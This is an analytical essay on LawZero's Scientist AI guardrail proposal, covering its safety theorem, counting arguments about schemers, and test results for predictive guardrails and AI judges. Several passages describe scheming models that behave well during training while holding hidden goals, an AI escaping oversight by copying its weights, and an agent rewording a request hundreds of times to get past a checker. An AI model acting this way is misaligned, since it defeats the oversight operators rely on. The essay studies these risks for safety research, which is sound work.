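The argument's first premise is that this kind of harm requires many coordinated underestimates. One bad reply is unlikely to cause it. The chatbot would have to make each person a little more vulnerable over a long period, and the Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in reply after reply. Bengio and colleagues restrict the argument to harms that need either many errors or very large ones.

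They then claim that Predictors with such a pattern of errors are rare. These Predictors must be rare among Predictors of similar accuracy, at every level of accuracy that training might reach. Being rare among all possible Predictors isn't enough, because most of those are useless.

The remaining premise is that training does not concentrate on these rare Predictors. Under consequence-invariance, training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, so nothing in the training signal leads towards the Predictors that would cause H. Bengio and colleagues compare a harmful Predictor to a needle in a haystack, which a search can find reliably only if some signal grows stronger as the search gets closer.

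### What makes a Predictor dangerous

The formal definition compares two deployments. In one, the Predictor Q works behind its own guardrail. In the other, the system withholds every answer. The residual risk of Q is

a(Q) = log-odds of H with Q behind its guardrail − log-odds of H with every answer withheld,

and a negative result counts as zero. Q is dangerous if a(Q) is greater than A_safe, a limit that people choose. Suppose the chance of H would be 0.1% if the chatbot never replied, and A_safe is 1. Q is then dangerous if the chance of H with Q on duty is above about 0.27%. The guardrail's threshold α applies to one answer at a time, while A_safe applies to the whole deployment.

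Both probabilities come from the Bayesian posterior and not from Q, so a Predictor can't make itself count as safe by reporting low numbers. The definition ignores motives, so it covers both a Predictor with a hidden goal and one without such a goal whose mistakes happen to have the same effect. This is sensible because both harm users, but it means the argument has to show that both kinds are rare. The definition also can't be applied directly, because nobody can calculate the posterior.

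### The theorem and its proof

A loss band is the set of all Predictors whose training error falls in the same narrow range. Before training, the network's weights are random. Imagine drawing an enormous number of random networks, sorting them into loss bands and finding the share of dangerous ones in each band. The largest of these shares is R_shell. Training may then increase the dangerous share within a band, and C_bad is a limit on how many times larger it can become, in any band and at any step of training. The theorem is

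probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The probability refers to the randomness in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

Suppose that at most one random network in a million is dangerous in any band, and that training multiplies this share by at most 50. Suppose also that after some training, 70% of runs have reached one band and 30% another. In each band, at most 50 Predictors in a million are dangerous. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is the average of the two shares, weighted by how often runs land in each band. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so this probability is at most 50 in a million, or 0.005%. The same reasoning works for any number of bands.

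The bound applies to each step separately. A developer who trained a Predictor and then picked one of 100 saved copies would have to multiply the bound by up to 100, though this would hardly matter if it were as small as Bengio and colleagues hope.

Given a value for C_bad, the theorem is simple algebra. Bengio and colleagues require only that C_bad be finite, which is a very weak condition. If one Predictor in a million is dangerous at the start and all of them are dangerous after training, C_bad is a million and the theorem's upper limit on the probability is 100%. The bound is useful only if the product of C_bad and R_shell is small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither number is directly computable in practice. Setting a stricter safety standard by lowering A_safe doesn't help either, because it classes more Predictors as dangerous and may therefore increase R_shell.

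### Ten thousand errors with one cause

Bengio and colleagues use the chatbot to give a sense of scale. Suppose H requires the Predictor to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 replies in all. Suppose also that 1% of the Predictors in a loss band would make any particular one of these errors. If the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all of them is

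0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

Now suppose instead that 1% of the Predictors in the band have a general tendency to underrate slow influence, and the rest do not. It is still true that 1% of Predictors make any particular error. But the Predictors that make one of these errors make all 10,000, so the dangerous share is 1%. Even if a flawed Predictor had a 0.01% chance of catching each reply, the share would be

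1% × 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37%.

The two calculations start from the same error rate, but their results differ by almost 20,000 orders of magnitude. Bengio and colleagues say that their 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. This is correct, since R_shell is defined as the true share, however the errors arise. But the calculation then gives no reason to believe that R_shell is small. Neural networks are useful because what they learn about one conversation changes their answers about thousands of similar ones, and their mistakes spread in the same way.

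The paper responds to this kind of worry by arguing that broad errors would raise the training error and move the Predictor into a different band. That helps less than it seems to, because R_shell is the largest share in any band, so flawed Predictors still count whichever band they move to. The flaw might also barely change the training error. If one training question in 10,000 concerned slow influence, and the flaw added 0.5 to the error on each of these, the average error would rise by 0.00005. Bengio and colleagues require training to give a minimum weight to questions about harm, which would make the flaw more visible, but slow influence might be a small part of those questions too.

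### When the agent supplies the plan

The premise about coordination is strongest when the Predictor produces the harmful plan. When the Predictor checks an agent that is already heading towards H, the agent supplies the plan, and the Predictor only has to fail to stop it.

An untrained Predictor would let every reply through the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting the network with answers near 50%, and their guardrail looks at the difference between two forecasts. The untrained Predictor reports about a 50% chance of harm whether or not the chatbot sends a reply, so the difference is close to zero and all 10,000 replies pass without any coordination. If the unchecked chatbot would cause H, almost every untrained Predictor is therefore dangerous under the definition, R_shell is close to 1, and the theorem rules out nothing. Bengio and colleagues count the 50% starting point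 in favour of safety because a dangerous underestimate requires a low number. That would be true of a guardrail that blocked everything above a fixed probability of harm, but it isn't true of one that uses the difference between forecasts.

Nobody would deploy an untrained checker, and the simplest test would expose one. The more realistic worry is a checker that has learned about most harms but almost nothing about slow influence. It would treat these replies just as the untrained network did. Restricting the theorem to bands of well-trained Predictors would exclude the untrained ones, but somebody would still have to show that such partial ignorance is rare in the remaining bands.

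A clever agent can also exploit errors that are unrelated to one another. If each rewording of a dangerous request has an independent 1% chance of getting past the checker, an agent that tries 300 versions has a 95% chance of success. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial questions outside the scope of their argument.

Some serious harms need very few errors. One of the paper's examples of H is an escape from human oversight, for instance by copying the system's weights to an outside server, which might take a single approved command. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of a single error is 1%, and the chance of three independent errors is one in a million. The argument doesn't cover harms that one mistaken approval could cause, although many operators would want a guardrail to prevent them.

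### From random networks to trained ones

Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a network with random weights is very unlikely to make the coordinated choices that a goal requires. That alone doesn't show that a trained network is unlikely to make them, since training can teach a network to translate French, which it also can't do with random weights.

Bengio and colleagues deal with part of this problem by comparing Predictors only within a loss band. But almost no random networks fall into the low-loss bands that matter. For a well-trained Predictor, the relevant figure is the share of dangerous networks among random ones that, by chance, predict as well as it does. Nobody has ever seen such a random network. It would already be able to model people, plans and deception, so we can infer very little about it from the lack of coordination in ordinary random networks.

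Researchers disagree more widely about what this kind of counting can show. In his report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith examined an argument that training will tend to produce schemers, which are AIs that behave well in training as a means to some other end. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well, but a schemer can have almost any goal, because behaving well in training helps it achieve that goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, and the argument's conclusion is that training will probably produce one.

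Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so an enormous number of functions fit all the examples and give nonsense everywhere else. The share of these functions that gets even half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. Yet trained networks do generalise. Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't infer what training will produce from which outcomes are most numerous, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

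That conclusion favors LawZero, but the reasoning behind it weakens LawZero's rarity premise. The premise is also part of a counting argument, though one with the opposite conclusion, that training will rarely produce a dangerous Predictor because such Predictors are rare. If training regularly finds functions that are extremely rare among those counted, the rarity of dangerous Predictors offers little reassurance that training will avoid them.

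The two sides also reach opposite answers because they count different things. Carlsmith counts the goals that a capable, goal-directed model might have, most of which are bad, while Bengio and colleagues count patterns of answers, most of which serve no goal. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares such disputes to Bertrand's paradox. In that puzzle, the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle depends on how the chord is drawn, which the word "random" doesn't specify. The chance is 1/3 if one picks two random points on the edge, 1/2 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle.

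Several people who replied to Belrose and Pope argued that one should count settings of a network's weights, or programs, instead of functions. A simple function corresponds to many more settings than a complicated one, so this count favours simple functions and correctly predicts that networks generalise. One sceptic reasonably asked what the counting adds once simplicity determines how much each function counts.

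This correction helps locate the weak point in LawZero's argument. R_shell is rightly defined using networks with random weights, but the figure of 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ comes from counting patterns of answers as though each answer could vary independently, which is also the mistake in the argument about addition. A pattern of 10,000 unrelated errors would be extremely rare among random weights. But a rule such as "harm comes quickly or not at all" produces the same 10,000 errors and, because it is simple, could be vastly more common.

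### Whether training could favour danger by accident

Even if dangerous Predictors were rare at the start, C_bad might be large. A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argued that only a tiny fraction of the weight settings that would make a gigantic network superintelligent would also make it friendly. The post's author replied that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution makes legs common. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares counting arguments about AI to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare for nature to have found them.

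The comparison is only partly fair to LawZero. Legs help an animal survive, so evolution selects for them, whereas Scientist AI's training would not reward a Predictor for causing harm. Any increase in the share of dangerous Predictors would have to be a side effect of rewarding accuracy.

Such a side effect could arise if most of the harm in the records follows its cause within a day. The rule "harm comes quickly or not at all" would then greatly reduce error early in training, and many runs might learn it before they learned the exceptions. For a while, most of the Predictors in some band could share the rule, even if hardly any random networks in that band did. C_bad would then be very large, even though no training signal referred to H. More training should correct the rule if the records contain enough slow harms, but the theorem is meant to cover every step of training.

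Some evidence also supports LawZero's side. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues searched for networks that classify their training examples almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new ones. Such networks exist, often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. In one case, ordinary training produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on new examples, even though there were networks all around it that scored below 53%. The researchers found the bad networks by rewarding failure on examples outside the training set. This fits the claim that training rarely produces a bad network unless something in the training signal favors one. But the experiment measured average accuracy, and a checker could be excellent on average and still miss slow influence.

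The earlier toy experiment, in which a coin-collecting agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, is also encouraging. One reply to Belrose and Pope points out that placing the coin elsewhere in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem, so a small amount of the right data may remove a bad shortcut. But the researchers knew which shortcut to look for, while the designers of a checker would have to think of slow influence before they could add examples of it.

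Bengio and colleagues suggest that adding controlled noise to training might also dilute any accidental concentration of dangerous Predictors. They say that the noise's effect on C_bad still needs to be studied in theory and in experiments.

### Learned inner goals

Training might build an inner goal into a network's weights, meaning a goal that is not part of the training objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, described systems that search internally for whatever scores highest on an objective of their own. A Predictor like this could answer accurately most of the time and underestimate harm only when an approval would serve its goal. All 10,000 errors would then come from one mechanism, so multiplying 10,000 small probabilities would be as uninformative here as it is for errors caused by shared ignorance.

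Bengio and colleagues answer that the theorem also covers inner goals. A Predictor can cause H only by departing from the posterior on questions about harm, and the training objective penalises every such departure. They add that an inner goal would have to show up in the Explainer's stated reasoning or else sustain a coherent pattern of wrong answers, and they argue that such patterns are rare.

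An AI with an inner goal could avoid the penalty by behaving well during training. According to one reply to Belrose and Pope, almost any goal is compatible with good results in training, because a schemer's best strategy is to give the right answers until training ends. This would be harder for the Predictor than for an ordinary agent. The Predictor has no memory between questions, so it would have to tell from the wording of a single question whether the answer would have real effects. A date later than any training record might be a clue, but training also includes questions about the future. The inner goal would also take up part of the network without improving its predictions. According to the same reply, deception takes extra computation because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but this may matter very little.

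Belrose and Pope doubt that inner goals would matter much even if they existed. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many surgical plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and picks the lowest score. They argue that generating more plans would eventually turn up ones that fool the scorer, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrator into cancelling all surgery. A system can therefore have an internal objective without coherently pursuing it. This makes a scheming checker less likely, but it isn't very reassuring about checkers in general, because a hospital that never operates is also a disaster.

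The goal might also enter through the posterior itself, if the best explanation of the training data involved a hidden malicious agent. Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior would describe this agent without having its aims. It would also assign a high probability to the harm the agent was planning, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This is a good answer for the posterior, but it doesn't cover a malicious process hidden in the weights. Such a process would make the Predictor depart from the posterior, so the argument again relies on the rarity premise.

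A hidden goal seems less likely than shared ignorance to make a checker dangerous, at least for a system trained this way. A hidden goal has to arise even though it doesn't improve the predictions, and then avoid a penalty aimed directly at its effects, while ignorance only requires that training stop too soon or contain too few of the right examples.

### A more detailed bound

An appendix to Bengio and colleagues' paper breaks the bound into parts. For a single loss band, it states that

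dangerous share after training ≤ exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ).

The last term makes the share small. Here d is roughly the number of independent ways in which Predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how unusual a dangerous pattern of errors is among them. The other three terms offset it. N is the number of different patterns that could lead to H. K₀ accounts for random networks being spread unevenly over the band. K measures how well the features that affect training, such as the slope of the error, happen to pick out dangerous Predictors. Bengio and colleagues expect K and ln N to depend on the number of errors needed for H, which they believe is far smaller than d.

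In the simplest case, a Predictor's errors form an arrow in a space with d dimensions, only m of which affect H. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, the harm-related dimensions account for m/d of its squared length on average. Suppose d is a million and m is 10,000, so the average is 1%, and a Predictor is dangerous if these dimensions account for at least 2%. At most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰ of Predictors are then dangerous, because random variation almost cancels out over so many dimensions.

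The result is very different with fewer independent dimensions. With d = 100 and m = 1, the average is still 1%, but about 16% of arrows reach 2%. The result therefore depends on how independently a network's answers can vary. Bengio and colleagues take d to be close to the number of questions the Predictor can answer, which is astronomically large. A real network has far fewer weights than that, and small changes to a trillion weights can't move its answers in more than a trillion independent directions. A trillion would still be plenty if all the directions were equally likely, but some changes to a network affect huge groups of related answers at once, so they aren't. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the bound can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions in which Predictors of similar accuracy vary most freely. A general tendency to underrate slow influence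 could well be one of these directions.

The detailed version improves on the main theorem because it weights each band by how often training lands there. The untrained networks that let everything through therefore stop affecting the bound once training has left their band. But the detailed version doesn't give values for K, K₀ or Ψ, and no one has estimated them for a real network.

### The result for unlimited computing power

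A simpler result in the same paper does not require C_bad to be small. As computing power grows, the Predictor's answers approach the posterior, so the guarded Predictor behaves more and more like a guardrail that uses the posterior itself. If that ideal guardrail keeps the residual risk within A_safe, the trained one does too in the limit. This argument involves no counting and doesn't assume anything about which Predictors training favours.

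The argument requires the ideal guardrail to be safe over a whole deployment, but the rule for single answers does not ensure this. Suppose each of 10,000 replies raises the log-odds of H by 0.01. An honest checker would approve every reply at α = 1. If the increases simply added up, the total would be 100, which would make even a very unlikely harm nearly certain. To keep the total within A_safe = 1, an operator could allow each reply an increase of only 0.0001, but the guardrail would then have to detect extremely small differences in risk. Bengio and colleagues say that real deployment requires establishing how the risks of single answers combine, and they leave the method to future work.

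The result also requires the Predictor to approach the posterior on the questions that matter, and some critics doubt that the design can achieve this. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that the system would have the same kinds of alignment failure as agentic AI. The introduction to Rob Wiblin's interview with Bengio, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, also mentions critics who expect the approach to be less technically solid in practice. These objections concern the whole design and do not address the theorem.

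Even if the design works, every real checker will have had only finite training, which is the case the main theorem was supposed to cover. But an operator can't use the theorem to get a probability that a particular checker is safe until somebody can estimate R_shell and C_bad, or show that a trained Predictor is close enough to the posterior on questions about harm.

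## How predictive guardrails have performed in tests

Several research groups have built guardrails that forecast what an agent's action will lead to. Their predictors are ordinary language models, trained in the same kind of way as the agents they check. Tests of these guardrails therefore measure how well forecasting works for checking agents. They can't show whether a checker trained to have no goals would be honest, because nobody has built one yet.

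### SafePred

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, February 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. In one example, an agent told to get a Python project running changes the version of Python that the operating system relies on. The project runs, but other software breaks, and the repair may mean reinstalling the system. A reactive guardrail, which judges only the current screen and the proposed action, would probably approve the change.

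Before each action, SafePred gives a language model the screen's contents, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, its last few steps and a list of safety policies. In a single response, the model predicts how the screen will change, how the action will affect the rest of the task and which policies the action would violate. The violations determine a risk score. If the score is above a fixed threshold, SafePred blocks the action and gives the agent an explanation and advice. The agent then revises its plan and tries again.

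This differs from LawZero's rule, which is based on how much an action raises the chance of harm. SafePred also does more than forecast. One of its policies requires every action to advance the user's task, and SafePred suggests what the agent should do instead.

Chen and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor. OS-Harm has tasks in everyday applications, where an attacker may have planted instructions or the agent may misbehave on its own. In WASP, the attacker plants instructions on GitHub and Reddit pages. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent complied with the safety policies and the share it completed.

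| Guardrail | OS-Harm: complied | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: complied | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Policies in the agent's prompt | 92% | 17% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard (reactive) | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These are good results, though a language model judged compliance. The evidence on delayed harm, which SafePred was meant to catch, is much weaker. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as carrying long-term risks, such as storing a password in plain text. The agent complied on 41 of them without a guardrail and on all 44 with SafePred. It also complied on all 44 with the general safety prompt, but completed only one. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35%, but that repeats the figure for the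 whole benchmark. Its other figures imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 tasks with SafePred, compared with 10 without a guardrail.

Compliance on the long-term tasks fell back to about 93% when the researchers removed either the long-term forecast or the advice about the agent's plan. In a separate test, guardrails labelled individual steps from WASP as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. This small lead in accuracy can hardly explain SafePred's large lead in completed tasks, so much of its benefit probably comes from the advice it gives the agent.

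Chen and colleagues also trained a small predictor, SafePred-8B, on about 1,500 forecasts by larger models. With it, the agent complied on 94% of OS-Harm tasks and completed 23%, so almost all the improvement in completion disappeared. The training forecasts also came from OS-Harm, so these results don't show how well the small model would do on unfamiliar tasks.

With Qwen3-Max as the predictor, the average OS-Harm task took about three times as long as it did without a guardrail and used 248,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), up from 133,000. HarmonyGuard was equally slow but used fewer tokens.

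### Whether more prediction makes agents safer

Other predictive guardrails followed. *JANUS* (2026) trained a guardrail on simulated runs and reported fewer successful attacks on four benchmarks. *DreamGuard* (2026) addresses the heavy computation needed for a language model to look ahead before every action. However, tests of a complete guardrail don't show whether the forecasts or some other part of it makes the agent safer.

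*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) compared three conditions that varied how much forecasts could affect an agent. In the first, the agent worked without forecasts. In the second, it could consult a predictor and ignore the answer. In the third, a gate blocked proposed actions that the predictor rated too risky. The researchers ran four agents, each with a copy of the same model as its predictor, in two environments. HarnessAudit contains digital office work, and its safety score falls when an agent uses tools, files or information it shouldn't. IS-Bench contains simulated household tasks.

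The table shows HarnessAudit scores out of 100.

| Agent | Safety, no forecasts | Safety, optional forecasts | Safety, gate | Completion, no forecasts | Completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

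Optional forecasts made two agents slightly safer and two slightly less safe. The agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their next action after consulting it, but the recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one never exceeded 20%. In some runs, an agent had already prepared an action and treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to proceed without further checks.

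The gate raised the safety scores of all four agents by 2.7 to 10.1 points, so for office work the paper's title is too negative about gates. But the gate also lowered GLM's completion score by 8.4 points and GPT's by 4.7, and the average task used 6.3 times as many tokens as it did without forecasts.

In the household tasks, the agents reached the goal in most runs, but without forecasts only 20% to 28% of runs were confirmed as both successful and safe. With the gate, this share rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini and fell from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM. It also fell by 0.6 points for Qwen and 1.5 points for GPT, which is probably too little to mean anything. When GPT could choose whether to consult a predictor in these tasks, it never did, but its share of safe successes still fell from 27.5% to 22.0%. Either chance or the mere presence of the extra tool can therefore move the result by more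 than five points.

### Risks several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts themselves. They gave seven models the beginning of a recorded run and asked whether a particular later action, up to six actions ahead in office work and three in household tasks, would break a safety rule. Overall accuracy stayed fairly stable, but for several models, recall (the share of risky actions the model flagged) dropped sharply after the first action. The models also became worse at naming the rule the agent would break.

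Accuracy can stay high despite such a decline because most actions are safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky and a predictor raises no false alarms. If it flags 40 of the risky ones, its accuracy is 99%. If it flags only 10, its accuracy is still 96%, but its recall falls from 80% to 20%. A developer who picks the predictor with the highest accuracy could easily pick one that misses most risky actions.

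The decline wasn't steady or universal. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate the environments agents work in, had comparatively stable recall when it judged the later action directly. This is mildly encouraging for efforts to train a dedicated predictor.

The test is also harsher than it looks, because a run can continue in many ways and Zhao and colleagues scored each forecast against the one continuation on record. If an agent has a 30% chance of publishing private data two actions later, even an ideal predictor that must answer "risky" or "not risky" will often be marked wrong. A probability would be a better answer, and LawZero's Predictor would return one. A guardrail also needs the chance of harm at any later point, which can be easier to estimate than the exact action that causes it.

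### Why corrupted forecasts still helped

With Qwen as the agent, Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictor's explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contained several folders. The safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but the completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The researchers infer that the agents don't faithfully use the forecasts' content.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because four of the five kinds of corruption changed the explanation but kept the predictor's verdict on whether the action was risky. The gate could therefore still block the same actions. A blocked agent without a useful explanation has trouble finding a safe way to do the task and may give up. This would account for both the higher safety and the lower completion. For Gemini, however, three of these four corruptions lowered both safety and completion, so explanations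 may matter more to some agents' safety than to others'.

The remaining corruption reversed the verdicts, so the gate tended to stop safe actions and allow risky ones. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 and its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. The agents broke few rules because they got almost nothing done, so a high safety score on its own is almost no evidence that a guardrail works.

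Zhao and colleagues also ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the actual result instead of a forecast. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with forecasts to 82.4, but Qwen's and GLM's scores hardly changed. Better forecasts of the next step would apparently not have helped those two agents. Some harm comes from a sequence of actions that each pass the check.

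In one household run, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor advised switching off the strip. The simulator didn't allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. The danger hadn't changed, but the predictor now put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the agent pour. One of the predictor's reasons was that pouring was the core of the task, so the importance of finishing the task had affected its estimate of risk. LawZero wants to prevent this kind of mixing by keeping preferences out of the Predictor. This is only one run, but it shows how a checker can become lenient without a hidden plan.

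### Judges that favour related models

Using the same model as agent and predictor is convenient, but the model might be too lenient when it assesses actions proposed by another copy of itself. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of bias in AI judges that grade or compare answers, which is a different task from forecasting harm.

A judge model may prefer answers from its own family because it is biased or because those answers are better, and the two are hard to separate. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four older families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each judge compared pairs of answers from different families, in both orders, and no judge saw its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 16 percentage points more support than it gave the others, but the other judges liked Qwen's answers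 too. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. On this measure, every judge favoured its own family, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. Adjusting for human judgements of quality did not shrink the effect.

Much of this bias may come from familiarity, which can produce a preference without any loyalty or plan. For the judges, each word fragment was about twice as predictable in text from their own model family, and adjusting for this reduced the measured bias by 61%.

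The order of the answers affected the verdicts far more than their origin did. When the researchers swapped the two answers, 55.4% of verdicts reversed, and 78.8% did for Gemma. Operators can detect a reversal by asking again with the order swapped, but they are then left without a usable verdict.

Other studies find that favouritism varies in size and direction. In *Play Favorites* (2025), which also adjusts for quality, GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference ranging from −38% to +90% across judges on one set of questions. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, while a Qwen judge marked its family down by 2.8%. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026),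 every judge of images and text that was tested favoured itself to some extent.

Whether this carries over to guardrails is unclear. Zhao and colleagues also ran their Qwen agent with predictors from other model families. The gate raised the agent's safety score by 2.7 points with Gemini and 3.7 with DeepSeek, compared with 8.3 when Qwen checked itself. If leniency towards models from the same family had been the main problem, Gemini and DeepSeek should have done better than Qwen. But the predictors also differ in skill, so there could still be a small bias.

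### Forecasting real events

AI systems have quickly become better at forecasting real events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, statistically indistinguishable from a tie, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still took the top four places, and a team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the best ten.

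ForecastBench, another ongoing comparison, has produced similar results. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that several systems could no longer be told apart from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

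Most of these questions ask what will happen, but a guardrail depends on answers to conditional questions about what will happen if an agent takes a certain action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that when the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters.

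### Why a good average says little about rare harms

Forecasting contests usually score the average error, which rare events barely affect. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 60% chance and a forecaster says 50%, the mistake adds 0.01 to the expected score. If a disaster has a 1% chance and the forecaster says 0.01%, the mistake adds only about 0.0001, even though the forecast is a hundred times too low.

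*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses on the rest scores about 0.125, where lower is better. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is somewhat better than chance on the others scores about 0.1. An operator who chose a guardrail by these scores would pick the second forecaster, but should want the first.

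Calibration tests have the same weakness. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that forecasts can pass the standard tests and still be unreliable for extreme events. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), OpenAI's o3 was almost always right when it gave an event a chance below 10%, but that range includes risks as different as 0.1% and 5%.

Real life happens only once, so nobody can observe the true chance of a rare event. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) therefore used simulated worlds. The researchers paused a simulation, gave 24 models a written report of its state, and then replayed it 1,000 times to see how often each event happened. In a city simulator, they asked about 940 events with a chance of 5% or less. Their true average chance was 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. No model did better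 than answering 5% every time, though more capable models overestimated less. The researchers ran the models with little or no extra reasoning, and the size of the error depended on how they asked the questions, so a carefully built guardrail might do considerably better.

If a predictor exaggerates rare dangers, a guardrail with a fixed limit will mostly refuse too often. A guardrail that compares two forecasts, as LawZero's would, could instead allow actions it should block. For example, if the predictor never goes below 5% for anything it considers possible, it would forecast 5% both times when the risk rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the action would pass. If the predictor instead raised both log-odds by the same amount, the error would cancel out. The average forecasts aren't enough to tell which of these errors the models make.

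In another experiment, Lee and colleagues asked models questions about a strategy game, then revealed one true fact about what happened later and asked again. Where the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, so on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. LawZero's rule depends on getting the size of such a change right.

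The models also set the upper end of their range too low when they forecast quantities that can grow, such as the number of measles cases in an American state. This error is dangerous under any rule. The true figure should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile a quarter of the time, but in historical measles data it exceeded it 82% of the time at 20 weeks, averaged over 28 models. The models made the same error in the strategy game. A model can therefore exaggerate the chance of a disaster that the question names and still underestimate how far a slow problem will grow.

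To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the commands a guardrail approves will cause a particular disaster, a tester needs about 3,000 independent approvals without that disaster. A forecasting contest with a few hundred questions can't provide that evidence, and an operator can't rerun the same month at a hospital 1,000 times to count how often its records are lost.

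## What must be shown before a checker can take over an agent's work

The guardrails that researchers have tested so far rely on ordinary language models for their forecasts. To replace those models with LawZero's Predictor, and to build a system around it that could do an agent's job, researchers would first need a contextualiser to produce the training data. They would then need a Predictor that separates facts from opinions, estimates rare harms well and survives a search for dangerous versions of it. Finally, they would need a guardrail that works on other developers' agents and a safety case for a complete agent. By late 2026 LawZero had proposed tests for parts of this sequence but had not reported passing any of them.

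### Turning text into reliable records

Suppose a newspaper prints "The regulator denied that Norvale had tested the heater." A correct record includes the newspaper, the regulator and the denial. If the contextualiser left out the regulator, the newspaper would appear to be making the denial.

The contextualiser's worst mistake is to label a claim as a factual observation, because the training target treats those observations as certain. If a dataset contained a billion claims and the contextualiser mislabelled one in 10,000, the Predictor would learn from 100,000 unproven statements as though they were measurements. Scattered mistakes would mostly make the Predictor less accurate about the subjects of the mislabelled claims, but mistakes that follow a pattern are worse. If the contextualiser labelled every company's test summary as a laboratory measurement, the Predictor would learn to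 treat companies' claims about the safety of all their products as reliable.

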